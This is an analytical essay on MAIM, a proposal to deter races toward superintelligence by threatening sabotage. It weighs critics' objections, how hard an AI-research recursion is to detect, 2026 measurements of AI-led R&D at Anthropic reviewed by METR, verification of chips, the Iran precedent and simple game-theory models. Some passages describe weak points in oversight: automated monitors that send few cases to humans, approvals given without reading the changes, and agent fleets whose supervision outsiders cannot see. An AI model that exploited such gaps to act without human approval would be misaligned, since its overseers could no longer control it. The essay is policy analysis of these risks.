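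The model also shows when restraint would fail. As AGI seems to come closer, less time remains to punish a cheater, so verification deters less just when cheating offers the greatest gain. The researchers recommend arranging early for rewards or penalties that would still matter after AGI arrives. Each side's share of AGI's benefits could depend on its earlier conduct, although the side that won the race would have to honor the arrangement. Mazarr's plan has room for such an agreement but does not include one.

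### The best answer from the authors of MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, before either RAND plan appeared, but their reply to the earlier commentary by Rehman and his co-authors applies to both plans. The commentary had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words describe the attempt to dominate everyone else through superintelligence, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defense. They add that the race itself creates the dangers the commentary blamed on MAIM, such as attacks based on poor intelligence. On this view, a promise not to attack would last only until one side believed the other was about to gain total power. The governments would then face the same crisis without an agreed ladder of responses or any practice in using it.

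They also question Frelinger and Mueller's hope that the runner-up could cope, because the gap may grow faster than the follower can adapt once the leader starts an intelligence recursion. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes the same criticism of Rideout. The RAND scholars have no good reply except that they think this case unlikely. A president who had promised not to attack, and then learned that China had begun a recursion inside a hardened site, could either break the promise and strike a target that was now much harder to destroy, or wait and hope that progress turned out to be slow.

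MAIM's advantage in this case is smaller than it looks, because nobody can force a rival to stay exposed. If China decided to bury its projects, American threats of sabotage would weaken year by year whether or not Washington had promised anything. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the expense of hardening to slow such a rival down. They say that other states, with proof of its intentions, could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", but they do not say what those steps would be. Once covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work, the main options left on their escalation ladder are missile strikes and a wider war.

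## Could a rival recognize a dangerous project in time?

Before a president could weigh a strike on a hidden recursion, intelligence officers would have to work out what the rival's AI systems were doing, then persuade their government that the result could be a lead worth fighting over. Critics of MAIM doubt that they could do either.

### Whether a lead of a few months is dangerous

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that superintelligence would necessarily let one country dominate the rest. Like MAIM's proponents, they fear losing control of AI. But they point out that from 2022 to 2025, AI improved gradually enough for people to adapt, and China stayed only about six months behind the United States. If that continues, no country will gain a decisive lead. Even if AI suddenly leapt forward, they argue, China could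 probably steal the American model, and nuclear powers might protect their forces well enough to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would break this pattern, because a country that had automated its research could leap ahead to superintelligence. A reader defending the MAIM paper made the point more precisely in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, arguing that the gap in capabilities is what endangers a state, and that a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capabilities when progress speeds up. If automated research sped up both countries tenfold, China's six-month lag would again amount to five years of progress at the old pace, even though Wildeford and Delaney would be right that the two countries were as close in time as before.

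But China would still match any given American model six months later, so the Americans would have only that long to turn their lead into a lasting advantage. Mazarr expects gradual change because fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex, and too subject to chance, for great intelligence to yield quick results, and because many discoveries would take years to validate and manufacture. Half a year is very little time to build a missile shield, though it might be enough to write a cyberweapon, which needs no factory. Hendrycks and Khoja list both among the possible superweapons. A brief lead is therefore most frightening where the AI's output is itself the weapon, and neither side has shown how much damage software alone could do to a nuclear power. If China could not automate its own research, the gap would widen every month, and the delays Mazarr describes would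 only postpone a lasting American advantage.

Mazarr adds that perceptions count at least as much as facts. In his reading, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a slow contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single clear threshold could change this. Governments that expect no leap have little reason to attack one another, or to look for signs of a leap.

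### Finding the line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks a rival could detect. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, which other countries can see coming and could not mistake for ordinary activity. AI development gives no such signal. A developer can approach fully automated research in steps too small to justify an attack, much as Soviet troops might have closed the roads to West Berlin one at a time. Abecassis, at MIRI, likewise expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, so no particular day would stand out as the time to act.

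A government could draw the line earlier, at models able to do AI research, whether or not anyone is using them for it. Abecassis doubts that this would help, because training a model to program well will probably also make it better at AI research, even if its developers aren't aiming for that. The line would therefore cover nearly every leading model.

A model's abilities also keep growing after the main training run, as developers train it further or give it tools and software for managing long tasks. A model that an inspector correctly certified as harmless in March could be dangerous by June.

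These difficulties shorten the breakout time, the interval between permitted work and a dangerous result. Barnett and Scher think the stability of a sabotage stand-off depends mainly on breakout time and on how well each state can see and sabotage the other's progress. A company that already has thousands of capable AI agents might only need to stop requiring human approval of their work.

### Two kinds of mistake

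In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, finds MAIM compelling but thinks the United States and China are both likely to misread each other. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage a project that was only a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and learn of a Chinese superintelligence too late.

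False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that China is running a recursion, and that American spies would report one 90 percent of the time if it existed and 10 percent of the time if it did not. In 1,000 such situations, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two in three alarms would be wrong, so a president would have good reason to hesitate even though the spies were good at their job.

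Arnold thinks governments will also watch the wrong things. Chips, datacenters and computing power are relatively easy to track, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for much less than leading American models cost. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The surprise did the United States little strategic harm, because R1 did not give China a lead. The example is still worrying because DeepSeek wanted the world to know about R1, whereas a government would try to hide a recursion.

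Spies would have many places to watch, including at least a dozen American developers of advanced models, some with several sites. Arnold thinks China would have an easier time spying, because American companies guard their secrets poorly, while the Chinese state can monitor its citizens closely and require companies to help it. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, though, so Americans can learn something about finished work. Either government could also spread false reports to look further behind than it was.

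An agent who copies a rival's research notes to check for a recursion also brings home whatever in them would help his own country start one, and the rival cannot tell which he was after. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors will eventually be able to check a project without revealing its secrets. Arnold objects that such inspectors do not exist yet and might arrive only after projects have crossed the critical thresholds.

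### The case for a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. They agree that a rival would not know what to avoid if the threat concerned something as vague as "AGI". But American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them in advance, and people still adjust their behavior.

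The infrastructure example is weaker support for a vague line than it seems. When a city loses power, everyone knows it, and the uncertainty is about who did it and how the United States will respond. With a recursion, the rival would be unsure whether the forbidden act had happened at all. That uncertainty mostly helps a government that plans to deny the act, whereas uncertainty about the response can frighten a cautious government.

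Hendrycks and Khoja also think there would be time to react. Abecassis had noted that some people expect a recursion to happen too fast for any response, and Arnold recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Nobody has observed a recursion, so projections are the only evidence. Even if the projections are right, the rival would have to detect the project, argue about the evidence and carry out the sabotage. If AI progress ran at ten times the usual pace, a government that took three months to do this would face a project that had made two and a half years' worth of normal progress. The government would need its tools of sabotage in place beforehand, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

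Their last reply is that governments could define the line more clearly over time. Regular talks would clarify what each side would not tolerate, a small act of sabotage would warn a rival that it had gone too far, and inspections would make earlier lines enforceable. Abecassis's objection about circularity applies to the inspections. Governments might avoid it by starting with what developers disclose for their own reasons, and one American company disclosed a good deal in 2026.

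### The recursion line in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began publishing how much of its research is done by AI, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

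In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or worked closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

If Anthropic's figures are right, the company had not crossed the recursion line. It had already written in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided, but might be able to sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

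An outsider could not confirm the 26 percent figure. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and used AI to help rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk in this approach and the lack of a standard method.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, which already matches the fleet of thousands in Hendrycks's example. Only human supervision keeps that fleet within what would be permitted, and a rival could not tell from satellite images or electricity use whether the agents were supervised.

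Anthropic's automated monitors check every action the agents take, but one of those systems passes only about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. The engineers who assign the tasks also supervise the work, and no obvious point separates thin supervision from none. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a different line, proposed by a group of international scientists, under which no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. A foreign government would find this no easier to monitor, because a person can approve a thousand changes without reading them.

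The best outside evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but warned that this number was very uncertain. METR's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

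This evidence supports both sides in the dispute over a sudden lead. A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up in the MAIM paper's illustration, and people still directed the work, as Mazarr would expect. But a rival that kept to the old pace would fall behind by another year of progress every year. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report does not show whether Chinese companies had sped up too.

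The assessment also supports Arnold's warning about what governments watch. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, so a rival counting chips would have missed it, as would a rival testing the models that Anthropic sold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Wildeford, who had earlier doubted that any country would leap ahead, as observing that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted.

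Anthropic and METR could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This uncertainty remained even though Anthropic had chosen the threshold and invited METR to review its report, and a foreign government would have worse evidence and more reason for suspicion.

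People disagree partly because it is hard to measure how much AI helps. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had described research in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

Even an accurate productivity figure would leave room for dispute about how much progress had sped up. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times the gain it saw at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary gain at around fivefold. A fivefold gain would therefore mean that progress had doubled by Redwood's estimate but barely changed by Anthropic's.

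A recursion line may also be set too late. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In that case, a country could gain much of a dangerous lead without crossing the line.

Anthropic published its measurements during a public debate about slowing down AI, when no foreign government had threatened to sabotage it. Some transparency can therefore come before any threat, which partly answers Abecassis. But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Most of the evidence a rival would need to judge whether a project had crossed the line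 would also help that rival race.

Chinese intelligence may know more than the American public does. If Hendrycks was right that a single flaw in Slack could expose almost everything at an American company, its spies could read many of the records Anthropic used for its index. Those records would not settle whether a project was dangerous, however. METR's researchers had authorized access and could question staff, but still disagreed among themselves about how to interpret what they saw.

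### What inspectors could check

Methods from nuclear inspection work best on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips at a declared site through visits and continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras that reveal tampering and checks of a building's design to rule out hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses both techniques at nuclear sites.

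Undeclared sites are harder to monitor than declared ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared datacenters, a reasonable view while training requires enormous ones. But developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites, which would give inspectors many more places to search for hidden clusters. Whistleblowers could still report a secret project, and officials could still trace each chip from the factory to its owner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large datacenters unnecessary even for work beyond the current frontier.

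An inspector could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. One solution would be chips that run finished models well but train new ones badly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that some of the specialized chips now on sale are not limited enough for this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could program chips to allow only one kind of work. But chips restricted to running finished models could still run automated researchers, which are themselves finished models. An inspector looking for large training runs might catch a recursion when it trained a successor, but could miss the research that came before.

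In 2026 much of the equipment needed to monitor AI projects was still a proposal. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended research programs on verification, a first fully verifiable datacenter, and efforts by intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other country's help. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was cautious about the signs that inspectors would look for. It judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research, and said an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

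Another comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power in a few large places and disclose how much they had, where it was and what it was doing. Inspectors could check the amount and location of declared chips with methods that largely exist already. Finding out what chips are doing is harder. METR needed nearly three months, a willing host and interviews with staff to do it, and its answer was a range so wide that both a worried government and a calm one could find support in it.

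## Would the threat of sabotage be strong enough to deter?

Suppose a government's spies correctly report that a rival is about to begin an intelligence recursion. Whether a threat of sabotage would deter the rival depends on whether sabotage can stop the project or only delay it, whether the government's leaders would carry out the threat, and whether the rival would mind the sabotage enough to give up.

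### Stopping a project or delaying it

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on the size of the target, because burying a large training site would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A country that lost its chips might therefore be unable to replace them quickly.

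Critics argue that an AI project could survive an attack or recover from it. MIRI's Abecassis expects developers to notice interference with a training run well before it ends, because they track the model's performance closely, and they can then go back to a saved copy. He thinks an attack on the hardware would also fall short, because the machines may be of different makes and belong to different companies, and operators could limit the damage by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a destroyed datacenter or move the training elsewhere, and that training depends less and less on a single central site. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

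The two sides disagree partly because Hendrycks and colleagues count only the few sites large enough to train a leading model as targets, while Mazarr counts the whole industry. Before a recursion starts, the smaller set is probably the right one to count. Once a country has automated researchers, it can run them in many ordinary datacenters, although it would still need a large site to train each new generation. Sabotage is therefore likely to work best before anyone has crossed the red line, but that is also when it is hardest to justify.

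A saboteur might also undermine a project without halting it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust its own AI with military work, which a decisive advantage would have to come from. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model could also count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would reassure a government that fears domination, but not one that fears losing control of AI, since two countries would then have the dangerous system.

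A delay matters most when the saboteur is close behind. If the United States leads China by six months, an attack that delays American developers by six months erases that lead. The same attack would help Russia much less, because Russia is too far behind to catch up in that time.

When both sides attack, the delays may cancel out. Abecassis reports that this commonly happened in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the parts of governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese players covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a scenario in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. The exercises are also weak evidence about the physical effects of sabotage, because somebody has to decide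 how much damage an attack does in a game, and there is no known attack on a leading AI project to base that on. They are better evidence of how people behave once sabotage begins, and these players accepted it as part of racing.

### What sabotage did to Iran's nuclear program

Iran's nuclear program is better evidence, because other states have attacked it secretly and openly. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have damaged, according to Abecassis. By June 2025, about fifteen years after the worm came to light, Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). A bomb needs about 90 percent, and a 2015 agreement had limited Iran to 3.67 percent.

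That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Trump said the program was "obliterated". Three months later, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American preemption in Iran.

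By November 2026 the comparison was less encouraging. Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran again at the end of February and again struck its nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but negotiations to limit Iran's nuclear work never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was or what state it was in. It had also lost track of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material and had never inspected the Isfahan plant. The State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

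Perry World House (2026), a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and make Iran negotiate away its program had not succeeded so far. This is compatible with the damage Reuters describes. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment, but nobody outside Iran could show that it had eliminated the stockpile, and it had not produced an agreement.

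The weights of a trained model are an AI project's equivalent of the uranium stockpile. Datacenters, like enrichment plants, are large, expensive and easy to find, but the weights they produce can survive their destruction. Weights are also easier to save than uranium because their owner can copy them and keep the copies anywhere. They are useless without chips to run on, though, so an attacker who could destroy the chips and block new supplies would still cause a long delay.

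In one respect, the comparison with Iran makes sabotage look more promising than it is. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its enemies were far stronger. An American attack on Chinese datacenters, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would have to succeed against a nuclear power with much better defenses.

It is also unclear whether to call Iran a failure of deterrence. The threat of attack did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent, but Iran had not visibly built a bomb. A defender of MAIM could fairly say that the strategy is mostly meant to delay a weapon until states can agree on something more stable. In Iran's case, the delay had not yet led to such an agreement.

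### Whether leaders would go through with it

A government that could sabotage a project might still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney see this as the biggest weakness in the threat. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider that before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile attack would be even riskier. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

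Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind as evidence that a vague red line can deter. But if the threat of nuclear retaliation protects the American power grid, it should also give some protection to the power plant beside a datacenter, which Hendrycks had said would be a sufficient target. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that China gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime but might accept a serious risk to avoid permanent defeat.

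Delaney thinks this motive would be strong. Most governments put their own survival first, and the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it considered hostile. It could promise not to do this to China, but it is hard to see what would make it keep the promise once it had an overwhelming advantage. Delaney suggests that the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. He expects the United States to be reluctant to restrict itself so strictly.

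China might also hesitate for reasons that have little to do with fear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a datacenter as unthinkable, so Chinese leaders would have to change their ideas about war and peace before they acted. Delaney adds that China may see no need to attack if progress is fairly slow, because it may trust that it can copy or steal American advances. A war over Taiwan would make attacks on American soil much easier to imagine, but by then neither government would be relying on MAIM to keep the peace.

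Even a sincere threat may fail if the other side thinks it is a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. He thinks Beijing could overcome this by escalating step by step, so that each small attack made the next warning easier to believe.

The threat also works only for a limited time. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. Uncertainty about red lines would encourage leaders to wait for better evidence, but a leader who waits may lose the chance to strike.

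### Does it matter who did it?

In the nuclear stand-off, each side would know who had attacked it and where to aim its response. Wildeford and Delaney think AI makes attackers much harder to identify. An attacker could use AI to imitate another country's way of writing code or communicating, and an attack carried out by many autonomous systems might have no identifiable operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a government expects its project to be sabotaged, the project looks like a bad investment, whoever is responsible. They are right about sabotage that only aims to make the project fail. Anonymity even makes the threat more believable, because a leader who expects to escape blame for sabotage has less reason to fear retaliation.

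Anonymity also causes other problems. Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since Russia has no other way to compete. If a Russian attack looked Chinese, Washington might punish Beijing for something it had not done, and Beijing would learn that holding back had not protected it. A government also cannot threaten to make a rival lose something other than the project itself without revealing who is making the threat.

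### How much the target stands to lose

The next question is whether the rival would mind being sabotaged enough to hold back. An example with invented numbers helps here. Score stopping voluntarily at zero and a successful sprint to superintelligence at 100. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and let *L* be how much worse off a government is after successful sabotage than if it had stopped of its own accord. The sprint is then worth

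100 × (1 − *s*) − *L* × *s*

This is above zero as long as *s* is below 100 / (100 + *L*). The government is assumed to care only about the average result.

| What being sabotaged costs beyond the project | *L* | Sprinting pays until *s* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| Some wasted money and equipment | 20 | about 83% |
| Severe damage to the rest of the country | 400 | 20% |

Rehman and his co-authors at RAND in effect put *L* at zero. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a country loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so the two outcomes are about equally bad. On that assumption, a government might as well continue its program, because it loses no more through sabotage than by halting.

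*L* is probably above zero. A government that stops as part of a mutual stand-off keeps its ordinary datacenters and can hope that its rival will stop too, while one that suffers sabotage loses equipment and money, and its rival may carry on. But a government that expects its rival to carry on regardless has more to gain from sprinting, because stopping would mean defeat. If it scored that defeat at −50, success would be worth 150 more than stopping, and with *L* at 20, sprinting would be the better choice until *s* reached about 88 percent.

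Sabotage that only delays a project deters even less. Suppose the sabotaged project still reaches superintelligence, and that reaching it late is worth 60. With *L* at 20, the government would have a net gain of 40 even if sabotage were certain to succeed. Abecassis makes this point when he says that a mere delay seems minor compared with the prospect of dominating the world.

A state that wants to deter such a rival has to raise *L*, which it could do by threatening the power grid, other industries or the armed forces, the sorts of targets Hendrycks and colleagues put at the top of their escalation ladder. This is why critics say MAIM shifts from denial to punishment. In the table, with *L* at 400, even sabotage that usually fails would be enough to deter. But a threat of punishment on that scale is also the hardest to believe. If the rival saw only a one in ten chance that the deterring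 state would carry it out, the expected loss would fall from 400 to 40, and sprinting would be worthwhile until *s* reached about 71 percent. The severe threat would then deter only slightly better than the mild one, with a greater risk of war.

Leaders do not decide only by the average expected outcome. Abecassis, who is otherwise skeptical, grants that a cautious government might hold back if it was likely to lose an enormous investment, even when the average favored trying. He also thinks private companies complicate matters, because a government might never deliberately choose to sprint. It might let its companies press on for fear that stepping in would ruin any chance it had of winning.

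Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down if China attacked. He argues that American voters care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a settlement in which both countries survive as major powers would satisfy most American aims. China could make backing down easier by slowing its own AI program at the same time, and a president could explain the American slowdown as a response to public worries about safety. Hawks might still prevail by calling any concession weakness.

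According to Wildeford and Delaney, a defiant American government could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them, and make it difficult for China to judge how far they had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage stand-off without agreed red lines. This strategy would reduce both *s* and the chance that China dared to attack. If both governments adopted it, little of MAIM would remain.

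### What sabotage might achieve without deterring anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a rival pursued superintelligence whatever the consequences, threats and sabotage would still be worthwhile, because the expense of hardening its projects against sabotage would slow the rival down and its refusal to negotiate would reveal that it meant to dominate. They do not expect any state to race this way if it foresaw such a response.

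They also want states to reserve their threats for the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a determined rival would choose a safer route. This is the most promising part of their reply. The example above treats the choice as all or nothing, but a government could also pursue superintelligence more slowly, with people still directing the research. If that route were worth 70 and carried a much lower risk of sabotage, even a fairly weak threat against recursion might be enough to make the government choose it. But the state making the threat would have to tell the two routes apart, and it would struggle to know whether people or AI systems were directing the work.

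Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect a solely American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. He multiplies the three to get about 25 percent for the whole sequence. As he defines the steps, though, the delay comes before the United States decides whether to back down, so the chance of a delay alone would be about 42 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, and they treat the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

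A six-month delay could give researchers time to work on controlling AI, which advocates of cooperation want. They might welcome the result of the tabletop exercises, in which both projects slowed down, for the same reason. Hawks, however, would gain only if China lost more time than the United States did.

The claim that sabotage reveals a rival's intentions has less support. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times. After the bombing, Iran shut them out of the damaged sites, and in November 2026 it argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. The IAEA board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran wanted a bomb or simply feared more airstrikes, since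 either would have been a reason to keep inspectors out. The refusal therefore did not provide the sort of confirmation that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Iran had tolerated frequent inspections while an attack was only a possibility, so a government that hopes to learn from its threats has a reason not to carry them out.

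## Would mutual vulnerability calm the race or provoke early attacks?

In March 2025, about a week after the MAIM paper came out, Rehman and colleagues argued that its threats could frighten rivals and still leave both countries less safe. Their argument is mainly about timing. Under MAD, a government that sees something alarming can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival finishes building a superintelligence, because it might not be able to stop the rival afterward. Checking the evidence uses up time in which sabotage would still work, so both countries are under pressure to strike quickly, and one of them could start a war over a harmless project. Mazarr adds that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars out of fear.

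This danger differs from the disarming first strike that worried nuclear strategists in the 1950s, because sabotaging an AI project does not disarm its owner. If China wrecked an American datacenter, the United States could still use its hackers and missiles against Chinese datacenters. Neither country therefore gains much by attacking first early in a race. The pressure to attack grows as one project nears completion, so the hair-trigger argument is strongest for the last months of a sprint.

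Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push governments toward early or mistaken attacks, and they call escalation "unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They even think that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. But they blame the race to superintelligence for these dangers. They argue that governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that MAIM's ladder of responses, talks about red lines, and inspections would make it better informed. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected calm to follow, as the stability of MAD had followed the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly.

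The critics compare MAIM with MAD, while Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with a race that has sabotage but no rules. Both could be right, since MAIM might be more dangerous than the Cold War stand-off but less dangerous than that race. A president would also want to know how it compares with a race in which both governments had promised not to attack.

### What evidence could separate the two claims

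If the race itself causes early attacks, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, people who have never heard of MAIM should launch them too. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The game's developers reported in 2024, before the MAIM paper appeared, that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's account of what causes the danger, but it doesn't test their remedy, because the players had no agreed escalation ladder or inspections.

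In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Belief in a decisive lead seems to make people aggressive whether or not they have a doctrine of sabotage, much as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. But MAIM works only if officials hold that belief, and its advocates are trying to spread it. An argument that persuaded a skeptical White House to take MAIM seriously might also make the administration quicker to strike.

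A better test would put similar groups of players through the same crisis and change only the rules. Some groups would have an escalation ladder and inspections, others only spies and hackers, and others a mutual promise not to attack. If MAIM calms a race, players with the ladder should strike later, less often and with milder measures, especially when the alarm is false. If Rehman and colleagues are right, players with sabotage tools ready should use them sooner. RAND's two-player game Breakwater, in which players decide whether to attack a rival's AI industry, comes close to this test. But RAND has published only early observations from it, and players don't face the real consequences of starting a war.

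Governments' responses to sabotage may eventually provide evidence on this question. After a first act of covert sabotage, the victim could ask for talks or bury its next project. Iran shut inspectors out of its damaged sites after the 2025 bombing, which is closer to what MAIM's critics fear, but Iran had suffered an open military attack rather than a warning at the lowest step of an escalation ladder.

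### A game of waiting

A small game with invented numbers shows how fear could lead to an attack that neither country wants. Each country either waits or strikes the other's AI project, and the table gives the payoff to the country making the choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

Peace is worth more than a successful strike, so neither country is aggressive by nature. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is then worth 3*p*, and striking is worth

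2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Waiting is better only if *p*, the probability that the rival will wait, is above one half. A government that thinks its rival is slightly more likely to strike than to wait will therefore strike first, even though both would have preferred peace.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* includes the same payoffs in a table of classic dilemmas. It explains that the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone, but that the players have to coordinate to reach it. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game with 10 in place of 3, which is why cooperation in it requires only 11 percent trust.

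Now suppose each government believes that, while both wait, there is a 25 percent chance that its rival will secretly finish a superintelligence and leave it with nothing. Waiting together is then worth only 0.75 × 3, or 2.25, so waiting is better only if 2.25*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 80 percent.

| Feared chance of a hidden breakthrough | Value of waiting together | How sure a government must be that its rival will wait |
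|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 59% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 80% |
| One third | 2 | No certainty is enough |

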